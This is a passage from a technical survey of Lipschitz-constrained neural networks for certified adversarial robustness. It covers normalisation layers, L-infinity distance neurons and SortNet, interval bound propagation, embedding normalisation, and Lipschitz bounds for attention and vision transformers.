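Batch normalisation amplifies activations more when they are smaller. Dividing the preceding layer's weights by 2.288 reduces the standard deviation of every channel by the same factor, and batch normalisation then reverses the reduction. The network still computes the same function, apart from the effect of ε₀, but a bound that leaves out batch normalisation falls by a factor of 2.288. A sound bound therefore includes the gain of every batch normalisation layer, computed from the stored variances. Subtracting the mean without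 dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem, because a fixed shift does not change distances. The formula for the gain applies only once the batch statistics are fixed, because during training they depend on the other images in the batch.

### Does the constraint cost expressive power?

A network of 1-Lipschitz layers can compute only 1-Lipschitz functions. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that the usual designs for such networks cannot compute every 1-Lipschitz function.

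They did not blame the Lipschitz condition itself. They measured how far each CIFAR-10 image lies from the nearest image of another class and found an L2 distance of at least 4.58 for 95% of them. They used such distances to construct a Lipschitz function that classifies these images correctly even after any change of up to half that distance, or 2.29. That is about 16 times the radius of 36/255 at which recent papers report certified accuracy. They admit that the function would probably do badly on new images, but it proves that the training data allow much more robustness.

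Their networks were far from this limit. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a network with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product of its two layer norms. Strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region, even on the training images. Adding layers helped little. A model that does poorly on its own training data is not flexible enough, so they looked for the cause in the kind of function it could represent.

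Their example is the absolute value, which is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network computes it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product rule gives a bound of 2. Huster and colleagues proved for the L-infinity norm that no chain of dense layers and ReLUs can represent |x| with a product of layer norms below 2. They extended the result to L2 in one line, arguing that a matrix's L2 norm never exceeds its L-infinity norm. This premise is false, because the column (1, 1) has an L2 norm of √2 and an L-infinity norm of 1.

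A weaker result holds in the L2 norm. Suppose every layer of a ReLU chain is 1-Lipschitz and the chain computes |x|. Between 0 and 1 the output changes as fast as the input, so no layer can shrink distances there. ReLU shrinks distances whenever it switches off a unit that depends on x, so all such units must be on between 0 and 1. The same holds between −1 and 0. The first layer is therefore linear from −1 to 1, and by the same reasoning so is every later layer. The whole chain is then linear on that interval, which contradicts the assumption that it computes |x|. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants must therefore exceed 1, although the argument does not establish by how much.

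This matters for certificates as well as for curve fitting. In the slides *Expressive Power of Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Zhang (2022) gives a dataset of three points on a line, with −1 and 1 in class 0 and 0 in class 1. The best possible certified radius is ½ for each point. To achieve it, a 1-Lipschitz score has to rise at full slope to the middle point and then fall at full slope, like an upside-down absolute value, so a ReLU chain can't reach that radius. Zhang also criticises the objection because it does not quantify how much radius the network must give up, and because it depends on activations that, like ReLU, never decrease as their input grows.

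One reply is to replace the activation function. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, argue that every layer must preserve the length of the gradient, which ReLU fails to do. They propose GroupSort, which divides the values in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. To compute |x|, for example, the first layer produces the pair (x, −x)/√2, GroupSort turns it into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final row (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, and so does their product. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with limited weight norms can approximate any Lipschitz function. According to Brau and colleagues, however, the proof limits the weights in the L-infinity norm and does not carry over directly to L2. The layer-by-layer bound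 can also remain loose when the weights are unconstrained. In the *ExLipBaB* experiment, it was 60% too high on average for GroupSort networks, though it was looser still for ReLU networks.

A network can also keep ReLU if it has residual connections. The CPL layer with θ = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 by the calculation for such layers. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The impossibility argument does not apply to residual networks because the direct connection carries the part of the change that ReLU discards.

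Huster and colleagues considered a third remedy, which tightens the bound without changing the network. For two layers with a ReLU between them, it takes the largest norm of the combined matrix over all patterns of active and inactive units. In the network for |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 when one unit is active and 0 when both are, so the method gives the correct bound of 1. But it also counts patterns that can never occur. Huster and colleagues constructed a 1-Lipschitz function for which it gives a bound of 2, and the error can grow without limit for functions that oscillate.

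The objection therefore holds for plain ReLU chains under the product rule, and GroupSort, absolute values or residual layers are better choices for such a network. The theorems behind these choices guarantee that a suitable network exists, but they do not limit its size or ensure that training finds it. Hu and colleagues still describe Lipschitz networks as often underfitting datasets as small as CIFAR-100. The theorems also cover only functions with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, it is unknown whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, such as the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

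## Normalising layers for the L-infinity norm

Orthogonal layers and spectral normalisation keep Euclidean distances from growing. Many requirements instead limit how much each pixel may change, which is an L-infinity limit. The corresponding operator norm of a weight matrix is different and much easier to compute.

### The row-sum norm

Suppose each input to a dense layer moves by at most ε. Each output is a weighted sum, as in the linear example, so the i-th output can move by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights in row i. The largest row sum sets the limit for the whole layer:

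$$\|W\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}| .$$

For the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the row sums are 3 and 1, so the norm is 3. The change (ε, ε) reaches it, because W turns it into (3ε, ε). The spectral norm of the same matrix is 2.288. Power iteration is unnecessary here, since a program only has to add up absolute values to get the exact norm, apart from rounding. For a convolution, the row sum of an output channel is the sum of the absolute values of all its kernel weights.

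To bring the norm down to 1, a program divides each row whose sum exceeds 1 by that sum. The first row becomes (2/3, 1/3) and the second stays at (0, 1). Dividing the whole matrix by 3 would also work, but it would unnecessarily shrink the second row to (0, 1/3). ReLU never increases L-infinity distances either, and Luo and colleagues prove the product rule for every p-norm, so a chain of rescaled layers is 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity.

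### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz in only one norm

An orthogonal matrix has an L2 constant of exactly 1, but its row sums can be large. For example, the rows of

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, yet each row sum is 4 × ½ = 2. Orthogonal n × n matrices with all entries equal to 1/√n or −1/√n exist for every power of two, and their row sums are n × 1/√n = √n. With 1,024 inputs, a change of 1/255 in every input can become a change of 32/255 in one output. The L2 length of the change stays the same, but the layer concentrates it in a single value.

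This stretching does not build up from layer to layer. Converting between the two norms shows that any network that is 1-Lipschitz in L2 has an L-infinity constant of at most √d for d inputs, however many layers it has. For CIFAR-10, this bound is 55.4.

Mixing the two norms in one product is an easy mistake to overlook. Suppose the first layer copies a single input to 1,024 units, and the second adds the copies with weights of 1/32. The first layer has an L-infinity constant of 1 and the second has an L2 constant of 1. Multiplying these constants gives 1, but the two layers together multiply the input by 1,024/32, or 32.

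### Why ordinary networks lose their signal

Under a row-sum limit of 1, a neuron that weights 1,024 inputs equally can give each a weight of at most 1/1,024. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the output has a standard deviation of √1,024/1,024, or 1/32. Under an L2 limit of 1, each weight could be 1/32, and the output's standard deviation would stay at 1. A neuron can also keep that standard deviation under the row-sum limit by putting all its weight on one input, but then the other inputs have no effect on its output.

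Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that a better activation function does not solve this problem. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that alternate row-sum-limited layers with elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations. The logical OR of d inputs shows why it holds. The all-zero input belongs to one class, and the d inputs with a single 1 belong to the other. Any two of these points are 1 apart in L-infinity, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify a radius of ½ around each.

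In the first layer of an ordinary network, switching input j from 0 to 1 changes a neuron's output by at most |wⱼ|. The neuron's absolute weights add up to at most 1, so its responses to the d possible switches do too. A neuron in the next layer combines such neurons with absolute weights that also add up to at most 1, so the same limit holds there and in every later layer. The responses of the difference between the two class scores then add up to at most 2, so at least one switch changes that difference by no more than 2/d. The margins on either side of that switch add up to at most 2/d, so one of them is at most 1/d. In L-infinity, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz classifier is half its margin, here at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs that is 0.00016, about 1/24 of one brightness step.

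The theorem is about OR problems, so it does not give the radius for a real dataset of photographs. But results for GroupSort, the sorting activation that removes the difficulty with |x|, suggest the limitation also matters in practice. GroupSort networks usually sort only pairs of values, because larger groups take more computation and are harder to train. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network needs at least 13 layers to find the largest of 3,072 inputs, whatever its width. Earlier work had used at most four. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a GroupSort network classified 97.0% of unaltered digits correctly and 34.0% under attack, but its certified accuracy was 2.0%.

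### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, dropped the weighted sum altogether. Their neuron computes the L-infinity distance between its input and a learned vector w, then adds a learned number b:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b = \max_j |x_j - w_j| + b .$$

By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x - w\|_\infty \;\le\; \|x - x'\|_\infty + \|x' - w\|_\infty ,$$

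so u(x) − u(x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖∞. Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit in the other direction. Since this holds for every neuron, the largest change in the layer's output is also at most ‖x − x′‖∞, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any w and b. The argument depends on the norm. If the neurons measured L2 distance, n identical neurons could each move by the full length of the input change, and together their outputs would move √n times as far.

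The output changes by the same amount as the input with the largest gap |xⱼ − wⱼ|, however many inputs there are. With w and b at zero, a single neuron returns the largest input, which is OR when the inputs are 0 or 1. If z is this value, the class scores −|z| and −|z − 1| have a margin of 1 at every point of the OR problem, and the certified radius is the full ½. The 2021 paper also proves that such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded set of inputs, using layers barely wider than the input.

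These networks are hard to train, because the gradient of a maximum is zero for every input except the largest. With ordinary training from a random start, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin with a smoother distance, the p-norm

$$\Big(\sum_j |x_j - w_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with p = 8. They raise p gradually to 1,000 and train the last epochs with the true maximum. The guarantee applies only to the final network, since distances with finite p do not give 1-Lipschitz layers. Distances are also never negative, so activations grow from layer to layer. To correct this, the network subtracts each unit's mean but omits batch normalisation's division by the standard deviation. Deeper networks trained worse than shallow ones until the authors set the starting weights so that each added layer initially passed its input through unchanged.

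### SortNet

A distance neuron uses only the largest gap and discards the rest. SortNet, the network that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built on their theorem, uses all of them:

$$u(x) = w^\top \mathrm{sort}\big(\sigma(x + b)\big), \qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le 1 .$$

Here b is a vector belonging to the neuron, σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation such as the absolute value, and sort arranges the results from largest to smallest. Adding b leaves differences between inputs unchanged, and σ cannot enlarge them. If no entry moves by more than ε before sorting, none does after it. The k largest entries can each fall by at most ε, so the k-th largest value can fall by at most ε, and the same reasoning applies to a rise. The final weighted sum moves by at most ε because its absolute weights add up to at most 1. With w = (1, 0, …, 0) and the absolute value as σ, the formula gives a distance neuron.

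SortNet therefore still limits a row sum, but it applies each weight to a rank in the sorted inputs instead of to a fixed input. In the OR problem, sorting moves the single 1 to the front of the list, so the first weight always multiplies it. A neuron that puts half its weight on the first rank responds with ½ whichever of the d switches is on, while an ordinary neuron has to divide a total weight of 1 among the switches.

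Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid sorting by fixing the weights at wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. During training, they drop each entry at random with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The largest entry is kept with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest becomes the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), so on average the result equals the weighted sum. The entries must not be negative, which the absolute value ensures. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 14 seconds on one graphics card, and certifying the whole test set took 8 seconds.

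### Training on propagated intervals

*Interval bound propagation* is an alternative to normalisation in L-infinity and is also deterministic. It starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for every input value and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. A linear layer turns the radius ε into |W|ε, the row sums of the absolute weights multiplied by ε (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). For the example matrix and ε = 0.1, the two outputs can move by up to 0.3 and 0.1.

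If the same matrix follows and both ReLUs in between are active, the ranges become 0.7 and 0.1, whereas the product of the two norms gives a bound of 0.9. Interval propagation is tighter because it keeps a separate range for every neuron. It also computes these ranges around a specific image, so a ReLU whose whole input range lies below zero adds nothing to later ranges. The ranges can still be far too wide in deep networks, because the method ignores how neurons vary together. During training, the loss penalises the worst scores that the ranges allow, which narrows the ranges around the training images without forcing the layers to be 1-Lipschitz everywhere.

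The strongest recent methods combine this penalty with adversarial training. CC-Dist, from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also trains the network to match the features of an adversarially trained copy. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches the copy's class probabilities instead. The combined loss is not a valid bound on the worst case, so after training a verifier proves robustness by splitting the problem into smaller cases. De Palma allows the verifier up to 600 seconds per image.

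### Where normalisation stands

The table gives certified accuracies in per cent. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network with a small ordinary network on top (2021) | 51.05 | 35.42 | 93.09 | 16.31 |
| SortNet, best version for each column (2022) | 56.94 | 40.39 | 93.40 | 18.18 |
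| Interval bound propagation alone | 55.99 | 35.28 | 93.80 | 19.82 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs (2026) | 64.43 | 35.05 | – | 27.61 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 65.08 | 35.84 | 93.98 | 28.19 |

The 35.42% was a record in 2021, two points above the previous best. Much of the later progress at 8/255 came from training. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) kept the distance neurons and changed the training strategy, which raised the certified accuracy of a pure distance network from 33.30% to 40.06%. SortNet's best result is only 0.33 points higher. However, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that SortNet clearly outperformed the distance network when both used the same simpler training.

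In 2026, interval-based training leads at the smaller radii and on MNIST, while SortNet still leads AD-CERT by 4.55 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Weak proofs can't explain this lead, because AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius is 36.69%, below the 40.39% that SortNet certifies. Nor can they explain the reversed order at 2/255, where SortNet's accuracy under attack is 57.83% and AD-CERT certifies 65.08%. The differences among the ReLU networks at 8/255 are much less conclusive. They span 0.6 points in the AD-CERT comparison, and the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's mean is ±0.5 points.

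De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius. He also notes that extra, artificially generated training images have improved 1-Lipschitz networks, so SortNet's 40.39% is the best result only among the methods compared here. All these guarantees reduce accuracy on unaltered images. SortNet classifies 54.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly at its 8/255 setting, compared with 73.55% for the adversarially trained network that AD-CERT uses as its teacher. The teacher still classifies 41.99% correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

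### Choosing the norm

A layer should be normalised in the norm used in the requirement, because a guarantee becomes much weaker when converted to another norm. For example, the L2 network AOL Large certifies 49.0% at an L2 radius of 108/255, but this guarantee covers all L-infinity changes only up to 1.95/255. AD-CERT, trained for L-infinity, certifies 65.08% at almost the same L-infinity radius. Similarly, SortNet certifies 40.39% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but this guarantee covers all L2 changes only up to a length of 8/255. AOL Large certifies 64.0% at an L2 radius 4.5 times as large.

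For an L-infinity requirement, the choice of network also depends on the radius and the time available for certification. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has higher certified accuracy than a ReLU network trained on interval bounds, and its proofs are faster. At 2/255, the ReLU network certifies more images if the user can wait for the verifier. If a system needs a certificate with every prediction, a 1-Lipschitz network may still be the better choice at the smaller radius, because Brau and colleagues show that its certificate requires only one forward pass.

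## Normalised embeddings, layer normalisation and attention

Systems that compare embeddings, such as image search, often divide each embedding by its length first. This is also called normalisation, but it limits only the embedding's size, and it can undo the guarantee of an encoder (the network that computes the embedding) built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers. Transformers contain a similar division in every layer, and their attention layers can also amplify small changes without limit.

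### Dividing an embedding by its length

Let z be an embedding, ‖z‖ its L2 length and u = z/‖z‖ the normalised embedding. Since u always has length 1, two normalised embeddings are never more than 2 apart. To see how fast u moves when z moves, take the derivative of each output zᵢ/‖z‖ with respect to each input zⱼ. By the quotient rule it is −zᵢzⱼ/‖z‖³, plus 1/‖z‖ if i = j. Together these derivatives form the Jacobian matrix

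$$J = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\,\big(I - u u^\top\big).$$

Normalising an embedding z divides it by its length ‖z‖. A small change along z has no effect on the result, because it changes only the length. The division multiplies a small change perpendicular to z by 1/‖z‖, so shorter embeddings are more sensitive.

Suppose a perturbation moves z from (0.05, 0) to (0, 0.05), a distance of 0.07. Normalisation maps these points to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, so the gain is 20. An embedding of length 0.001 would allow a gain of 1,000. Spectral normalisation can make the problem worse, because layers that shrink the signal produce shorter embeddings.

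Dividing an embedding z by max(‖z‖, c) instead of ‖z‖, where c is a positive constant, limits the gain to 1/c everywhere. This multiplies embeddings shorter than c by 1/c. For longer ones, the Jacobian has norm 1/‖z‖, which is below 1/c. A straight line between two embeddings crosses the sphere of radius c at most twice, so it has at most three pieces. On each piece the output moves at most 1/c times as far as the input, and adding up the pieces gives the same limit for the whole line.

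The value of c matters more than whether the function includes one. PyTorch's standard normalising function has this form, but its default floor of 10⁻¹² guarantees only that the gain is at most 10¹². With a larger floor, embeddings shorter than c end up with a length below 1, so they do not lie on the unit sphere. If c exceeds the length of every embedding, the step divides them all by the same constant, and the system in effect compares unnormalised embeddings.

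One can also keep the ordinary division and compute a limit on the change in direction for each input. If the perturbation can move z by at most η, and η is less than ‖z‖, the direction of z turns by at most arcsin(η/‖z‖). With η = 0.14, that is 8 degrees for an embedding of length 1 and 44 degrees for one of length 0.2. For an embedding of length 0.05 there is no limit. The system has to store the length before the division to compute this limit.

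### What a Lipschitz encoder guarantees for retrieval

Suppose the encoder, including any normalisation, is L-Lipschitz, and the system answers with the label of the nearest reference embedding. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest reference and d₂ the distance to the nearest reference with a different label. A perturbation δ moves the embedding by at most L‖δ‖, so by the triangle inequality no distance changes by more than that. The nearest reference is then at most d₁ + L‖δ‖ away, and every reference with a different label is at least d₂ − L‖δ‖ away. The answer cannot change while d₁ + L‖δ‖ is below d₂ − L‖δ‖, which means

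$$\|\delta\| < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2L}.$$

With d₁ = 0.40, d₂ = 0.90 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.25, or about 64/255 in L2. If the same distances come from a 1-Lipschitz encoder followed by normalisation with a divisor of at least 0.05, L is 20 and the radius falls to 0.0125, or about 3/255. Multiplying all embeddings by a constant does not change the radius, because d₂ − d₁ and L scale by the same factor.

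Systems that store cosine similarities can convert them to distances. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so distances of 0.40 and 0.90 correspond to similarities of 0.92 and 0.595. The conversion fails for embeddings that the floor has left shorter than 1.

Using the distance D between two references improves the formula with little extra computation. The points equally far from both references form a flat boundary, and the embedding is (d₂² − d₁²)/(2D) away from it. With D = 1, this gives 0.325 instead of 0.25. The system has to compute this value for every reference with a different label and use the smallest, because the nearest of these references may not have the nearest boundary.

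The guarantee covers only the label. To guarantee that the nearest reference also stays the same, d₂ must be the distance to the second-nearest reference, whatever its label. A guarantee that the top ten results stay the same, in any order, depends on the gap between the tenth and eleventh distances. If an attacker can also alter the reference images by the same amount, each distance can change twice as much and the denominator becomes 4L.

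Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove a general result: if the label stays the same within a distance r of the embedding, and the encoder is L-Lipschitz around the input, then the label stays the same within r/L of the input. Their classifier compares the embedding with a few learned prototypes for each class. Comparing raw pixels instead of embeddings would give L = 1, but they point out that Euclidean distance between images means little.

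The guarantee is easily lost, as their encoder shows. During training they add Gaussian noise to the images and penalise the encoder whenever an embedding moves more than L times as far as its input. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the resulting model kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.20, while the models without the constraint essentially collapsed. Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical, because noise samples only some of the possible changes. Random directions usually miss the worst change by a wide margin, as in the linear example, so an L measured with random noise shouldn't be used in the retrieval formula. Neither should an L measured after robust fine-tuning, which lowers an encoder's sensitivity without proving a limit.

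### Layer normalisation

A transformer treats an image or a text as a sequence of tokens, which are vectors for small image patches or pieces of words. Most transformers apply layer normalisation to each token several times:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon_0}} + \beta .$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own D features, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε₀ is a tiny constant. Unlike batch normalisation, whose gain is fixed after training, layer normalisation computes the variance from each input, so an attacker can look for inputs where the variance is small.

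Without ε₀, γ and β, the formula subtracts the mean, divides the result by its length and multiplies it by √D. The last two steps are the same as in the normalised embedding, and the gain is 1/σ. For example, a token with two features, (1.001, 0.999), has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so the output is (1, −1). Swapping the features gives (−1, 1). The inputs are 0.0028 apart and the outputs are 2.8 apart, so the gain is 1,000. The gain grows without limit as the two features approach each other.

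The constant ε₀ keeps the denominator from falling below √ε₀. With γ = 1, the L2 gain is therefore at most 1/√ε₀, which is 316 for the common setting of 10⁻⁵. In the example, the gain drops from 1,000 to about 300. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, derived an L-infinity bound that also grows as 1/√ε₀. For 512 features it is about 162,000, and they describe it as loose. Multiplying the L2 bound by √512 gives a much tighter L-infinity bound of 7,155. Both are too large for a useful certificate for a deep network. With 24 layer normalisations in a row, the L2 product bound is 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰, even if everything else is 1-Lipschitz.

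LipsFormer, a transformer built from Lipschitz components (Qi et al., 2023), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is an orthogonal projection, which never increases L2 distances, so only the learned factor γ can amplify a change. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) uses the same replacement and takes the largest absolute value of γ as the layer's Lipschitz constant. Removing the normalisation altogether is simpler but can seriously reduce accuracy, according to *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023).

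### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. Fixed matrices turn token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the layer computes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where d is the number of features in a query. The softmax, which turns scores into the weights P, is harmless on its own. Luo and colleagues prove that its L2 constant is exactly ½, correcting the value of 1 in earlier work. The trouble comes from the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ. Both factors depend on the input, so the score changes faster when the tokens are larger.

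Kim and colleagues proved that this layer is not Lipschitz in any p-norm. The case of one feature per token contains the whole idea. Let the query, key and value all equal the token itself, and drop the scaling. If token i is 0, all its scores are 0 and it gives every token the same weight. The derivative of its output with respect to itself is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N},$$

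where Var is the ordinary variance of the N tokens. For the tokens 0, s and −s, this is 2s²/3 + 1/3. With s = 10 the derivative is 67, and with s = 100 it is 6,667. A slight move of the first token away from 0 shifts its weight from one distant token to the other, and the output swings with it. No constant works for every s.

The theorem assumes that tokens can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image transformer with smooth layers has a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues object that this is of little use, because the constant may be enormous and depends on the range of the tokens at every later layer. Layer normalisation limits that range. When γ = 1 and β = 0, it gives each token a length of at most √D, which bounds the gain of the attention layer that follows. However, the product of the layers' gains then includes layer normalisation's own gain.

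### Changing the attention scores

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖². A token far from the query then receives almost no weight, so it barely affects the output. For the tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative at 0 now peaks at about 1.65, when s is near 1.35, and falls towards 1 as s grows. Their proof also requires queries and keys to share one matrix in each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel). With separate matrices, the layer is still not Lipschitz.

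The bound grows with the number of tokens N, as log N in the L-infinity norm and as √N log N in L2. For a layer with one head, 64 features and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the L2 bound is about 10 with 64 tokens and 75 with 1,024. Multiplying the bounds for six of the 64-token layers gives more than one million. A numerical search for the worst input supported the log N growth in L-infinity. In L2 the search found slower growth than √N log N, so either the bound is loose or the search missed the worst inputs.

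Switching to distance-based attention does little harm to accuracy by itself. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict the next character of English text and measured the test loss, where lower is better. With a fixed learning rate, the best ordinary transformer reached 1.017 and the best one with distance-based attention reached 1.008. Dividing each attention layer by its bound raised the loss to 1.246 with two layers, compared with 1.061 for ordinary attention, although using sixteen layers reduced it to 1.029. These experiments concerned stable and invertible training and did not certify any predictions.

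LipschitzNorm, which Dasoulas and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the dot product and rescales the scores. Brau and colleagues describe it as the lighter approach. In the three-token example, dividing every score by s², the square of the largest token, reduces the derivative from 2s²/3 + 1/3 to 1 for any s. However, large tokens can then no longer produce sharply focused attention, in which one token gets nearly all the weight.

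LipsFormer scores tokens by cosine similarity, which divides queries and keys by their lengths, so it needs the same floor on the divisor as a normalised embedding. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the official code sets this floor to zero, which may make any Lipschitz bound impossible. LipsFormer also leaves its weight matrices unconstrained during training. Its published results include ordinary accuracy on ImageNet but, as Menon and colleagues note, no measured Lipschitz bound or robust accuracy.

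### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues limited the weights after every training step and removed layer normalisation. They made each residual connection a weighted average, (N − 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the block's output, where N is now the number of layers. They also divided attention scores by d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as the tokens stay within a fixed size. One of their methods for limiting the weights, the spectral soft cap, lowers large singular values and barely changes small ones. It replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³ and then t with t + αt³. With α = 0.1, a value of 1 becomes 0.973, while 0.2 stays at 0.200.

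They trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
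| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model with a bound of 10 loses almost half the accuracy. The last model matches the ordinary one after training on four times as much text, but its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, because a margin of 10 divided by 10²⁶⁴ is far below the smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can store. The averaging keeps the bound from growing with depth only if each block has a constant of at most 1. With 12 layers and a block constant of 100, each layer multiplies the bound by 11/12 + 100/12, or 9.25.

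The last model's true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. This suggests that the network operates far from the worst case, but activations from one batch can't support a certificate. On the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was better than that of a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

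These bounds measure a vector by its root mean square, which is its L2 length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and take the largest value over all tokens. They are therefore not comparable with the L2 constants of image classifiers. For example, the same paper reports a dense CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 15.2. The network has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so its bound in L2 is 15.2 × √(10/3,072), or 0.87. It withstood L2 attacks better than an ordinary network with the same 45% accuracy and a bound of 7,618.8. The paper reports no such test for the transformers.

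### Certified accuracy of vision transformers

A few vision transformers do have L2 certificates. *CertViT* (2023) adapts pre-trained models to distance-based attention and then reduces the norms of their layers. It notes that simply forcing the Lipschitz constant down leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* tests a Lipschitz attention layer, OLSA, and a "spatial MLP", which mixes tokens with learned weights that do not depend on the input. Menon and colleagues' network, LipShiFT, drops attention and shifts some channels between neighbouring positions, as LipNeXt does. The table compares their certified accuracies at an L2 radius of 36/255 with that of the convolutional network LiResNet, all trained without extra generated images.

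| Network | How positions exchange information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Distance-based attention | 33.1% | 9.1% |
| Transformer with OLSA | Lipschitz attention | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Transformer with spatial MLP | Fixed learned weights | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 63.2% | 34.1% |
| LiResNet | Convolutions | 66.3% | 37.8% |

LiResNet's figures come from the paper's width experiment and are for a network with the same depth and width as the OLSA and spatial MLP models. The paper's comparison with transformers instead uses 66.9% and 38.3%, which appear in the width experiment as the results for a network twice as wide.

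The networks without input-dependent attention do best. CertViT classifies 75.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with LipShiFT's 71.8%, but certifies barely half as many. On TinyImageNet its certified accuracy is 2.3%. LipShiFT's certified radii may be too large, because Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate (the share of activations that training randomly switches off). This is valid only if the deployed network scales its activations down by that factor. Many implementations instead scale them up during training and leave them unchanged afterwards, in which case a dropout rate of 0.1 would make the radii about 11% too large.

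The OLSA model and CertViT both have certificates at the usual radius of 36/255. Brau and colleagues' conclusion that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models is therefore too strong if taken literally. But the best attention model in the table trails LiResNet by almost ten percentage points on both datasets, and later training methods that use generated images have raised a LiResNet variant to 78.1% on CIFAR-10. For a deterministic L2 certificate, a convolutional or shift-based network is currently the better choice.

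## Training for margin and computing a certified radius

Anyone who knows a network's Lipschitz constant can use it, together with a prediction's margin, to compute a certified radius for that prediction. Training has to make the margins large enough for the radii to be useful.

### From margin to radius

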